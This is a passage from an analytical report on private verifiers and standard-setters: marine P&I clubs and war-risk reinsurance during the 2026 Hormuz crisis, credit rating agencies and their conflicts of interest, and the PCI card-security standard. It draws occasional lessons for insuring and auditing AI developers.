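Governments also tightened the rules in those years. From July 1998 the International Safety Management Code, compulsory under the SOLAS treaty, required owners of some types of ship to adopt documented safety procedures and gave owners of other types longer to comply. Marine Link's *ISM Compliant Ships Make Fewer Claims* (1999) reports that when the Swedish Club compared the two groups over four years, claims for the first group had fallen by about 30% relative to the second. The types differ in other ways, so the code may not explain the whole gap, but the clearest improvement in an insurer's own data still followed a legal requirement.

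### Cover that ports demand

An owner who dislikes a club's conditions cannot sail without insurance, because international conventions on oil pollution require shipowners to carry liability cover. Tizes, in *The Insurance Chokepoint*, describes how this works under the 1992 convention on oil spills from tankers and the 2001 convention on spills of ships' own fuel. The club issues a document called a Blue Card to the flag state, the flag state issues an insurance certificate based on it, and officials check the certificate when the ship enters port. Another convention, agreed in Nairobi in 2007, deals with the cost of removing wrecks.

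Governments therefore create much of the demand that gives the clubs their power. Bennett's *Environmental governance and private actors* (2000) describes governments as using liability law and compulsory insurance to enrol the clubs in regulation. In return, the clubs gain some say over the rules, and Bennett warns against letting private interests decide the policy's goals.

The conventions require insurance but not membership of a Group club, so a flag state can accept a certificate from an obscure insurer. IUMI (2025), the international association of marine insurers, reports on a review of oil spills that involved insurers outside the Group. By 2021 the review had identified 147 incidents, and in 44 of them the ship had no insurer or nobody could identify one. Those incidents predate most of the fleet that now carries Russian oil outside the clubs.

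Governments have tried to close the gap. According to IUMI's *Report from the Legal Committee (LEG 111)*, the International Maritime Organization's revised guidelines contain criteria for accepting insurance certificates. But in October 2025 Türkiye was still asking other states to share lists of reputable insurers, after an incident in which it struggled to verify a policy. Its paper, *Insurer's liabilities and verification of insurance policies* (IOPC Funds, 2025), treats uninsured and unsafe ships as a single risk.

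### The Strait of Hormuz in March 2026

The clubs depend on reinsurers much as shipowners depend on the clubs. After the United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026, reinsurers reconsidered their exposure to war in the Persian Gulf. Schuler reported that within days traffic through the Strait of Hormuz had dropped from about 138 ships a day to as few as 28. Many reports said shipowners had lost their war insurance.

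The cover that lapsed was much narrower. The clubs' ordinary mutual cover and the excess war cover that goes with it continued. Reinsurers used their right to cancel at 72 hours' notice to withdraw war cover from the fixed-price commercial products that clubs sell, mostly to charterers and operators of smaller craft. The clubs passed the cancellation on because they did not want to carry the risk alone. Mertens (2026), in *Notice of Cancellation in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business*, says that West had first received notice from its own reinsurers.

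That notice, Skuld's *General notice of cancellation in respect of certain war risks* (2026) and the UK P&I Club's *War Notice of Cancellation* (2026) all exclude the same waters, bounded by a line from Oman to the border of Iran and Pakistan. The coordinates match to a tenth of a minute of arc. Clubs in different countries adopted the same contract term within a few days, without a treaty. This is strong evidence that reinsurers can harmonise terms across borders when they want to, although an exclusion is much easier to copy than a safety inspection.

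Higher prices brought the cover back. Lloyd's List's *P&I clubs hit Middle East war risk buyback deadline* reported that the same reinsurance markets were selling it again within the week, and that all twelve clubs were thought to have a replacement in place by the deadline. Skuld announced that its replacement was available on March 9, four days after the old cover ended. A tug operator who had paid about $25,000 a year might now pay $30,000 a week, and fewer than half of customers seemed likely to buy the new cover.

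The reinsurers also set conditions on ships' conduct. Brokers said a ship must not have called at an Israeli port since October 7, 2023, and must not call at one on the insured voyage. On March 12 the reinsurers tightened the terms again. The UK Club's customers then needed the club's approval before each passage through the strait (Beveridge, 2026, *Extension of Cover for War Liabilities in the Persian/Arabian Gulf*).

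Most shipowners insure their hulls against war separately. Lloyd's List reported that the benchmark price of a week's cover in the Gulf rose from 0.15–0.25% of the ship's value to 1%, or $1m for a $100m tanker. For ships with American, British or Israeli connections, it rose to as much as 3%.

Industry bodies disagreed about whether insurance kept ships out of the strait. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which passes security warnings to merchant ships, thought the availability of cover might be the main constraint. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers and so had a reputation to defend, replied that captains and owners were staying away because the passage was too dangerous. At least 11 people had died by then, and 88% of the insurers that answered the association's survey were still willing to insure hulls against war risks.

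An American attempt to supply insurance gives the association some support. Washington announced a $40bn reinsurance facility for the strait in March, but two months later it had covered no ships (Sellers, *Washington's $40 billion Hormuz insurance fix*). If owners had lacked only insurance, some would presumably have used it. But brokers told (Re)in Asia (*No policies written under US Hormuz insurance facility since March launch*, 2026) that the facility was unworkable without a naval escort, so it was a poor test of demand. *Marine insurers count $2bn bill* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the private market stayed open throughout, at a high price.

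Some ships kept sailing. The Lloyd's Market Association cited a count of 111 passages by larger cargo ships in roughly the first three weeks of March. More than 60% of the traffic had links to Iran or had negotiated Iran's consent. The ships heading west into the Gulf were largely under sanctions or part of the "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry sanctioned oil outside the mainstream market. London reinsurers' terms had little influence on these owners.

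### The fleet outside the clubs

Governments had already used marine insurance to enforce sanctions. In July 2012 the European Union banned its companies from insuring or reinsuring shipments of Iranian oil. The clubs relied so heavily on European reinsurers that the ban also affected tankers from countries that had not adopted it. Iran's exports fell sharply, though American banking sanctions and Europe's refusal to buy the oil also contributed. Japan still wanted to import some of the oil, so it passed a law under which the state guaranteed the missing cover. Even in 2012, a determined government could provide a substitute for the clubs' reinsurance.

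In December 2022 the G7 countries and their allies tried a more selective refusal on Russia. Their companies could insure and carry Russian crude to other countries only if it sold for no more than $60 a barrel. Traders who wanted to pay more needed ships and insurance from elsewhere, so they assembled a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers. Russian companies insure some of these ships. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2025) found that the fleet had expanded significantly and let Russia circumvent the cap, and that there were serious doubts about whether its insurance would pay for a large spill.

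Estimates of the fleet's size range from several hundred tankers to well over 1,000, depending on which ships the analyst includes. For comparison, KSE counted about 14,000 active tankers worldwide. Kpler (2026), a company that sells shipping data, says that ships flying false flags make up 29% of what it calls the dark fleet. No flag state supervises such a ship, and an insurance certificate in the name of a state that never registered it is worthless.

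This fleet's accident rate is hard to compare with that of the clubs' ships, because many of its owners conceal their ships' movements and avoid ports with strict inspectors. Its age, false flags and doubtful insurance suggest higher risk and make it less likely that anyone will pay when an accident happens.

The clubs' refusal to insure a ship works only if its owner has no substitute, and even a much worse substitute can be enough. A Group club offers access to more than $3bn of cover, but a shadow tanker's owner needs only a certificate that some flag state will accept, or a convincing forgery, and a buyer who asks no further questions. The owner can pay for finding both out of the high price of Russian or Iranian oil traded in breach of sanctions.

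Lawful alternatives are growing too. India has set up a maritime insurance pool with a state guarantee. An industry source told Business Standard (*Shipping insurance costs likely to fall 25% with Bharat Maritime Pool*) that the pool could cut the cost of war cover for Hormuz and the Red Sea by 15 to 25% if the guarantee replaced outside reinsurance. Such a pool could impose safety standards as strict as the clubs', but its members would no longer need London's reinsurers, so those reinsurers could not make them follow the same rules as everyone else.

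## Credit rating agencies

In April 1909 the American publisher John Moody began selling a book that graded railway bonds by letter. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and buyers want to know how likely the borrower is to default, or miss a payment. Few buyers had time to study every railway's accounts, so Moody did it for them, much as the surveyors at Lloyd's had graded hulls for underwriters.

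Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, all private agencies, now dominate the business. Their scales use slightly different symbols, but all run in steps called notches from triple-A, for the borrowers least likely to default, down to C or D. Bonds rated BBB− or above are "investment grade", and those below are "speculative grade", or junk. A Norwegian pension fund can use the scale to compare a Brazilian mining company with a German retailer without reading either one's accounts.

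No treaty created the credit rating scale, and investors used it before any law required it. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that the ratings in Moody's first volume changed bond yields, the returns that buyers demand, although no regulation or investment mandate yet referred to them.

### Rating triggers

An agency's power over borrowers comes from other people's contracts, since it does not lend money itself. If a pension fund's trustees allow their manager to hold only investment-grade bonds, the manager has to sell a borrower's bonds when their rating falls from BBB− to BB+. A loan agreement may raise the interest rate after a downgrade. Other contracts require a downgraded firm to hand over collateral, which is cash or securities that the other party can keep if the firm fails to pay. Lawyers call such a clause a rating trigger, and Kisgen (2018) notes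 that many company contracts and bonds contain one.

These clauses proved dangerous for the insurer American International Group (AIG) in 2008. AIG had sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond. By the end of 2007, its swaps covered $527bn of debt (McDonald and Paulson, 2015, *AIG in Hindsight*). The swaps that caused trouble covered $78bn of securities backed by mixed pools of debt, including many mortgages. Most of the contracts required AIG to post collateral once the insured securities had lost a certain amount of value, and that amount often depended on AIG's own credit rating.

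Suppose a contract covers $100m of securities and lets AIG post no collateral for the first 4% of losses while it has a double-A rating. If the securities fall to $85m, AIG posts $11m, which is the $15m loss minus the $4m allowance. If the agencies then downgrade AIG and the allowance drops to zero, AIG must post another $4m at once, although the securities' value hasn't changed. Goldman Sachs had a 4% allowance in contracts covering $17.1bn, and the French bank Société Générale had an 8% allowance in contracts covering $18.6bn.

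On Monday, September 15, 2008, all three agencies cut AIG's rating below AA−. McDonald and Paulson give the collateral figures for that day and the previous Friday.

| AIG's swaps on mixed pools of debt | September 12 | September 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral that all buyers demanded | $23.4bn | $32.0bn |
| Collateral that AIG had posted | $18.9bn | $19.6bn |
| Shortfall | $4.5bn | $12.4bn |
| Société Générale's demand alone | $4.3bn | $9.8bn |

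An 8% allowance on Société Générale's contracts is only about $1.5bn, so other contract terms or falling prices must explain the rest of the bank's $5.5bn increase. In August, AIG had warned that downgrades could bring demands for more than $14bn, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008). On September 16, the Federal Reserve pledged $85bn to save AIG.

AIG had other problems besides the downgrade triggers. It had lent out its life insurers' securities and put much of the cash it received into mortgage investments, and on the same Monday it had to return $5.2bn to the borrowers. But the triggers drained cash from AIG when it was least able to raise any, and many counterparties made their demands at once. An agency that can foresee such a collapse also has a reason to put off the downgrade.

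### From investors paying to issuers paying

Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings, usually by subscription. In 1970 Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds, and S&P followed in 1974. *Reputation and competition* (Becker and Milbourn, 2009), an early draft of a study of Fitch's growth, repeats one explanation, that photocopying had become cheap and subscribers could share the ratings they bought. Issuers were easier to charge because they needed the rating to sell their bonds. In 2008 S&P's fee for most corporate bonds was up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. A company borrowing $500m might pay $212,500 to the firm rating it. Shipowners came to choose and pay their classification societies in the same way.

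*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap between the two agencies' decisions as a natural experiment to measure the effect of charging issuers. It compared the agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in company finances could not explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

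The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save the typical borrower in the sample roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings can still be accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same two switches and found that the agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting default, and quicker to do so. A company that pays for a rating may also give the agency private information, some of it favourable, which could justify a higher rating. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found looks more like favouritism, though private information may also matter most for weaker borrowers. Given both papers, it is hard to say how much of the increase was inflation.

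Charging investors again would not remove every conflict of interest. Investors who own a bond want its rating to rise, while those betting against it want it to fall. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research that found preliminary evidence that people acting as raters leaned towards their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice.

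### The regulatory licence

The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that the agencies owe their success to selling "regulatory licences". American bank regulators had restricted banks to investment-grade bonds since the 1930s, and later rules let insurers and brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. A good rating therefore gives a company access to investors who otherwise could not hold its debt, or could do so only at greater cost, and the company would pay for that access even if nobody believed the rating.

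The economist Lawrence White (2009) told the US Senate that such rules had given the agencies' judgments the "force of law". In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, also limited whose ratings counted for regulatory purposes by creating a category of nationally recognised agencies. Only three firms were in that category at the end of 2000.

Bank capital rules spread the regulatory use of credit ratings internationally. Under the standard approach in Basel II, an agreement that banking regulators reached in 2004, a bank needed about $1.6m of capital to lend $100m to a company rated AA, and $8m if the company was rated BBB. A bank could also reduce the capital it needed by buying credit protection from a highly rated seller. AIG described $379bn of its swaps as providing "regulatory capital relief", mostly to European banks.

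A rating's value as information is hard to separate from its value in satisfying regulations, because both depend on the same letters. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found a case in which only the legal status changed. The Canadian agency Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS) was already publishing ratings of American companies when the SEC recognised it in February 2003. Recognition meant that investors could use those ratings to satisfy regulations. Yields then moved towards the level that the DBRS ratings implied. For each notch by which DBRS rated a company above the other agencies, the company's borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points. The effect was larger close to the investment-grade line, where regulation matters most.

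*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) similarly found that when companies bought a third rating, it mattered mainly at the boundary between junk and investment grade and added little information about default. Many rules and private indices used the lower of two ratings but the middle one of three. If S&P rates a company BBB− and Moody's places it one notch lower, a BBB− from Fitch therefore moves it from junk to investment grade.

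Partnoy's argument cannot be the whole explanation, since Moody's ratings moved prices in 1909 without any regulatory licence. But by the time nearly every large borrower felt it needed a rating, regulators in many countries had spent decades requiring investors to pay attention to ratings. The agencies' later dominance is therefore poor evidence of what a private standard can achieve through market forces alone.

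### Does competition make verifiers stricter?

Rating agencies have long argued that pleasing issuers would hurt their own business, because a rating that investors distrust is worthless. In economists' models, reputation keeps a firm honest if the future profits from being trusted exceed what it could earn now by cutting corners. Competition could weaken this incentive by reducing those future profits, but it could also strengthen it, because customers can punish a bad agency only if they can switch to another.

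Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using Fitch's expansion. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its growth varied widely between industries. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most of the transport sector. They compared how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed as competition increased in each industry.

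As Fitch's market share grew, the ratings went up and became less closely related to bond yields. S&P's also became worse at predicting default. Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Accounting ratios predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, so the decline probably didn't happen because default was harder to predict there.

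That result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined it and found no link between Fitch's share and higher ratings after controlling for other differences between industries. Evidence from other markets is mixed. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt worldwide from 2000 to 2016, growth in Fitch's share is associated with higher ratings from Moody's and S&P, but growth in DBRS's share is associated with lower ones. Research cited in Becker and Milbourn's draft found that the quality of insurance company ratings improved when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, which had held a monopoly on them.

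One possible reading is that a second verifier helps by giving customers an alternative, while a third mostly reduces the profits that make a reputation worth protecting. These studies are too few to establish this, but they undermine the common assumption that more competition makes verifiers more careful, particularly when the inspected firm picks the verifier. AI developers who hire their own auditors will also be choosing who inspects them.

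### The triple-A mortgage securities

In the early 2000s investment banks bought large numbers of American home loans, pooled them and sold claims on the pool in layers. Losses hit the bottom layer first and the top layer last, so the agencies could rate the top layer triple-A even when many of the borrowers were risky.

The head of the official US inquiry into the financial crisis said in *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* (2010) that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to $869bn of mortgage securities in 2006, and that 83% were later downgraded. A downgraded security can still pay, and some of these eventually repaid most of what they owed, but triple-A was supposed to mean that investors hardly needed to worry. House prices had fallen by only about 4% from their peak when Moody's began its mass downgrades in July 2007.

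The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies. It blamed faulty models, pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share and weak public oversight. Moody's revenue from rating complex products grew by 523% between 1998 and 2007. A manufacturer may need a bond rated every few years, but an investment bank brought the agencies one deal after another and could take the next one elsewhere. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that securities rated by just one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as we would expect if issuers had shopped around for the most generous rating.

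Conflicts of interest do not fully explain the failure, because companies also pay for their own ratings, and those proved much more reliable. In 2009, the worst year of the crisis for corporate defaults, about one in 300 of the companies S&P rated investment-grade defaulted, compared with roughly one in ten of those it rated speculative-grade. Concern for their reputation may have restrained agencies more in the corporate market, but companies were also easier to rate.

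### Why company ratings were easier

The agencies had a long record of which companies failed, covering thousands of companies and many recessions. Although a recession hurts most companies, they were otherwise fairly independent of each other, so a mistake in rating an airline had little bearing on a brewery's rating. For mortgage securities, the agencies had a short record, gathered mostly while house prices were rising, and a single assumption about national house prices affected thousands of ratings.

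A hypothetical pool of 100 mortgages shows how much that assumption matters. Each has a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million, so a triple-A rating looks cautious.

Now suppose there is a one in 20 chance of a national housing slump, in which each mortgage has a 40% chance of default. Without a slump, each has about a 3.2% chance. The average is still 5%, so past default rates might look the same. But in a slump we should expect about 40 defaults, and the top layer will almost certainly lose money. Its overall chance of a loss is now about one in 20. An analyst who had seen only years without a slump could not tell from the data which description was right.

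A verifier's good record with a familiar product is therefore weak evidence about its judgment of a new one. Before relying on its grades, an insurer or a customer would want to know how many failures the verifier has studied and whether those failures had separate causes. Loss data for advanced AI are sparse and many systems share models, so verifiers have few failures to study, and those failures are likely to have common causes. Harmonised checking could add to the danger, because if every verifier uses the same flawed test, they will all approve the same unsafe systems and nobody will have a dissenting grade to compare.

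### What reform changed

The United States tried to end the regulatory licence with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and gave the SEC more power to supervise the rating agencies. Mollengarden, writing in a Yale law journal, calls the process that followed haphazard and argues that Congress chose the wrong remedy, because investors' overreliance on ratings does not mean they should ignore them. Partnoy's *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings* (2017) is more critical, arguing that regulators still relied on ratings widely and that the large agencies remained very profitable while giving investors little information.

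Congress also exposed the agencies to greater liability for ratings that issuers quoted in their prospectuses. In July 2010, the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required prospectuses for many asset-backed securities to include ratings, so new sales stalled. The law relied so heavily on these private verifiers that their refusal forced the SEC to stop enforcing the requirement within days.

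The European Union went further in supervising the agencies. Since 2011 a single authority, the European Securities and Markets Authority, has registered and inspected them, with the power to fine them. A 2013 law lets investors sue an agency that breaks the rules intentionally or through gross negligence, and requires issuers of certain repackaged securities to change agencies periodically. Neither reform abolished the issuer-pays model, and European bank capital rules still use ratings.

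The old problems have reappeared in private credit, where investment funds and insurers lend to companies directly instead of buying public bonds. Many of these loans have private ratings, which only the borrower and its lenders see, often from smaller agencies. A better rating lets an American life insurer hold less capital. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state insurance regulators, compared a small sample of private ratings with its own analysts' assessments and found the private ones nearly three notches higher on average. It later withdrew the analysis, so the figure may be unreliable. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that commercial incentives could lead smaller agencies to inflate ratings. Since January 2026 the association's analysts have been able to challenge a rating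 that differs from their own view by three notches or more.

These private ratings also lack a check that public ratings have. Anyone can compare Moody's rating of a public bond with the bond's price and, eventually, with whether the borrower repaid. Because outsiders never see the private ratings, a lenient agency risks less damage to its reputation.

### A common scale without a common practice

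Moody's, S&P and Fitch harmonised how lenders around the world describe default risk, but they did not make borrowers equally safe, and mostly did not try to. A company rated B can still borrow if it pays a higher rate, and some lenders specialise in such companies. Insurers could likewise grade every AI model on one scale, but premiums based on those grades would still let developers choose their own precautions.

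A scale changes behaviour more when something important depends on a particular grade. Kisgen found that when Moody's changed how it adjusted companies' accounts in 2006, the affected companies altered their borrowing and investment in response. Companies near the investment-grade line have an especially strong reason to keep debt down. But companies can reach BBB− in many ways, and one with steady profits can borrow far more than one whose profits swing.

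## The payment card industry's security standard

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require every business that handles card numbers, whatever country it trades in, to follow the same list of precautions, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Rating agencies, by contrast, grade borrowers but don't require them to reduce their risk. Visa launched the standard in 2004, according to Verizon's *Payment security compliance declines* (2019). Two years later the networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains it.

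The networks wanted a standard because a shop that leaks card numbers rarely suffers the resulting fraud. Thieves use the numbers elsewhere, and the cardholder's bank or another merchant bears the loss.

### The controls and who checks them

The standard has 12 main requirements, which the previous version divided into 252 controls and 440 test procedures, according to Verizon's *Methodology*. Merchants must not keep a card's security code after the bank approves the payment. They must encrypt card numbers sent over the internet, change the default settings on equipment, and install patches for critical vulnerabilities within 30 days.

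The current version is 4.0.1, and all its requirements have been mandatory since March 31, 2025 (Bolton, *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Requirements*, 2026). One of the newer controls requires online merchants to list and authorise every script (a small program that runs in the customer's browser) on their payment pages. Many scripts come from outside suppliers, and an attacker who alters one can copy card numbers as customers type them. The security company Source Defense counts 51,968 scripts on payment pages across about 7,000 websites in an appendix to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). An attack of this kind on an airline in 2018 affected 380,000 transactions.

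Large merchants usually hire a Qualified Security Assessor, an inspector approved by the Council, to examine their systems and write a report each year. Visa's threshold for a large merchant is six million Visa transactions a year. Most smaller merchants complete a self-assessment questionnaire instead, and many also need a quarterly scan by an approved company. A supermarket chain and a bakery can therefore both call themselves compliant on very different evidence. The merchant chooses and pays the assessor, as a shipowner does with a classification society, although the Council can withdraw its approval for poor work.

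### From the network to the shop

Suppose a Portuguese shoe shop sells online and a bank in Lisbon handles its card payments. Visa has a contract with the bank but not with the shop. The bank promises Visa that its merchants will follow the standard, and writes that duty into its contract with the shop. The shop must in turn require it of the company that hosts its website. A term passed down through contracts like this is called a flow-down clause. Here, each party needs the one above it to take cards.

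If thieves steal 200,000 card numbers through the website, the shop has to pay for an investigation by an approved firm. The networks then charge the Lisbon bank "assessments", which include fines for breaking the rules and larger sums to compensate cardholders' banks for fraud and replacement cards. At a hypothetical €5 a card, replacement alone would cost €1m. The bank passes these charges on to the shop. It may not need to sue, because it receives the shop's card takings first and can keep some of them back.

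The shop may also have to hire an outside assessor every year from then on, however small it is. In a bad case, the bank ends the contract and adds the shop to Mastercard's list of terminated merchants. Other banks check the list, so the shop may be unable to find one that will process its card payments.

### How many firms comply

Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security assessments, has published compliance figures since 2010. Its main measure comes from interim checks, which assessors carry out some months before the annual assessment is due. Nearly all the firms checked had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures indicate how many kept every control in place between assessments.

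| Year of check | All firms | Asia-Pacific | Europe, Middle East and Africa | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48% | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 55% | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 52% | 78% | 46% (Europe) | 40% |
| 2018 | 37% | 70% | 48% | 20% |
| 2019 | 28% | 87% | – | – |
| 2020 | 43% | 85% | – | – |
| 2021 | 39% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 32% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 14% | – | – | – |

Firms in different regions were subject to the same written standard, but those in Asia were far more likely to meet all of it. The Paypers' *PCI compliance drops to 52 percent, hospitality shows the lowest rate* lists possible reasons, including the timing of each region's rollout, the age of IT systems and how much a culture values awards. The mix of firms sampled may also have differed between regions.

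A change in the sample explains much of the improvement in compliance in 2020. Verizon's *The State of Compliance* (2022) reports that Asia-Pacific's share of the data rose from 9% to 23% that year. If those are shares of firms, compliance outside Asia-Pacific rose from about 22% to 31%, and Asia-Pacific's larger share accounts for roughly half of the overall increase.

The low figure for 2023 should also be read with care. Verizon's percentages imply a sample of about 63 firms, of which nine were fully compliant, and many were preparing for the new version of the standard. Although a smaller share of firms met the whole standard than in 2015, the average firm was missing only 4.5% of the controls, down from 6.8%.

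None of these figures covers the small merchants that assess themselves, and Verizon does not know what share of the world's outside assessments it sees. But Verizon reported the same pattern in 2015, when only 28.6% of firms were still compliant a year after passing, according to Digital Transactions' *Nearly Two-Thirds of Organizations Fall Out of PCI Compliance a Year Later* (2015). An annual certificate is therefore weak evidence about a firm's security for the rest of the year.

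### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, an American company that processed card payments for other businesses, reportedly passed its assessment in April 2008. Later that year, intruders who had first got in through a weakness in a web form installed software that read card numbers as they crossed Heartland's internal network. They took more than 100 million numbers. The standard requires encryption on public networks, but Verizon lists encrypting traffic on a firm's own network as an example of going beyond the standard. Heartland could therefore have met the encryption requirements and still exposed those numbers.

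Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors in March 2009, after the breach, but let it keep processing payments on probation and restored it within months. Cutting it off would have stopped card payments at many shops that had done nothing wrong. Heartland agreed to pay up to $60m to settle claims from banks that had issued Visa cards.

Attackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013. Its chief executive said an assessor had certified in September that the company met the standard. The attackers got in with a login they had stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor, then put software on the tills that copied card data from memory. Target's detection system raised alerts, but staff did not act on them in time. An assessor who visits once a year can easily verify that such a system is installed, but can't easily tell whether staff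 will respond to its alerts.

The networks replied that firms like these had passed an assessment but later fallen out of compliance. Ellen Richey, then Visa's chief risk officer, said in 2009 that no company had yet been found to have been compliant when it was breached.

### Can the reply be tested?

If every breached firm is found to have been non-compliant, that could be strong evidence that compliance protects firms, depending on how many firms comply. Suppose compliance gave no protection and half of all firms were compliant at any moment. The chance that ten breached firms would all be non-compliant would then be about one in 1,000. If only 14% of firms were compliant, as in Verizon's 2023 sample, the chance would be about one in five, and the same record would be weak evidence.

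But investigators examine breached firms more closely than anyone examines firms that escaped attack. They know that something failed at a breached firm, and can search hundreds of controls for the lapse. If a successful theft counts as proof that a control was missing, Richey's statement is true by definition.

Visa also had money at stake in the answer. Under the programme it then used to compensate cardholders' banks, it could charge the merchant's bank only if a violation of the standard could have allowed the theft.

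Verizon's data allow a rough comparison. eWeek reported in 2018 that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed breach had the requirement for logging and monitoring in place at the time. In the 2023 interim checks, 60% of firms did. Good monitoring may well stop an intrusion before it becomes a breach, but the figures come from different years and the breached firms faced a more thorough examination. A better test would match interim reports, which assessors write before anyone knows who will be attacked, with later breaches.

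Chris Novak, a Verizon expert, warns in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Security Insights with EUCM Speaker Chris Novak* that firms that maintain compliance do not necessarily have more effective controls.

### Making the merchant bear the loss

To deal with counterfeit cards, the networks changed who paid for the fraud instead of ordering shops to buy terminals that read chips. A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief can copy it onto a blank card. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes copying nearly useless, but only if the shop's terminal can read the chip.

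Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, describes the American rule for fraud losses. If a customer's bank has issued a chip card and the shop can't read the chip, the shop bears the loss. If both or neither have adopted chips, the bank bears it. U.S. Payments Forum's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* stresses that the rule did not require shops to adopt chips, and that a shop that missed the date faced no penalty beyond bearing the fraud losses.

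The Canadian dates below are from Global Payments' *Chip Liability Shift*, and the Australian dates are from King's *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (2019). The British result is from Credit Connect's *Chip and PIN hits 20 year milestone*. The early estimate for Canada is from The Green Sheet, and the American figure is Visa's own (2019).

| Country | Date of the shift | Counterfeit fraud afterwards |
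|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | January 2005 | Down 95% over 20 years |
| Canada (Visa) | October 2010 (foreign), March 2011 (domestic) | Down 49% |
| Australia | April 2013 and April 2014, depending on the network | Rose at first, then hit its lowest level since chips arrived in 2017 |
| United States, all Visa merchants | October 2015 | Down 62% by March 2019 |

Australia's delay supports the idea that the terminals mattered. Its cash machines did not have to read chips until the end of 2016, and King attributes the initial increase to criminals who used counterfeit cards there in the meantime.

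The American success is less clear than Visa's figure suggests. Hayashi found that counterfeit fraud on debit cards using networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but rose to 9.1 cents by 2021. It was 8.0 cents in 2023, according to Kansas City Fed figures. Thieves can damage the chip on a fake card so that the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead. Visa's figure includes credit cards and stops in 2019, which may explain some of the difference.

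Criminals also moved online, where a chip does not help. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) estimates that in-person card fraud in the United States fell from $3.68bn to $2.91bn in the year after the shift, while remote fraud rose from $3.40bn to $4.57bn. Online shopping was growing anyway, so not all of the increase was fraud displaced from shops.

The shift did get merchants to install chip terminals. Hayashi reports that transactions in which a chip terminal read a chip card rose from under 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

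Shifting fraud losses to merchants has some advantages over prescribing a control. Each merchant can work out whether the precaution is worth its price. A café that would lose $50 a year to counterfeit cards can reasonably put off buying a $500 terminal, while an electronics shop that would lose $20,000 will buy one at once. No assessor has to certify anything, because the payment record shows whether the terminal read the chip. Merchants also can't comply through paperwork alone, since the losses continue until the terminal works.

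The method depends on losses being easy to trace, and losses from stolen data often aren't. A thief may use a card number months later in another country, and the bank may never learn which shop leaked it. The merchant must also be able to pay. A retailer can cover the losses from a series of counterfeit purchases, but a firm with too few assets to pay for the damage it causes would ignore most of the loss.

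It can also weaken the other side's incentives. Many countries paired the chip with a PIN, which stops a thief from using a stolen card. The big American networks let customers sign instead, and in 2018 they stopped requiring a signature. Hayashi found that between 2015 and 2021, fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on those networks almost tripled, and merchants came to bear more of the in-person losses than banks did.

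### How much the law helped

No national law in the United States requires merchants to follow PCI DSS, and only a few states have written parts of it into law. Minnesota passed a law in 2007 that bans merchants from keeping security codes and some other card data, and lets banks recover their costs from a merchant that breaks the ban. Since 2010, Nevada has required businesses that take cards to comply with the standard itself. Washington made large merchants and processors liable in 2010 for the cost of replacing cards after a breach caused by their carelessness, but exempted any that an assessor had recently certified as compliant.

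These three states have about 5% of the American population, and they passed their laws years after the standard was introduced. Those laws cannot be the reason a shop in Portugal or Thailand follows it. The evidence on this point supports the claim that the networks harmonised a requirement without legislation.

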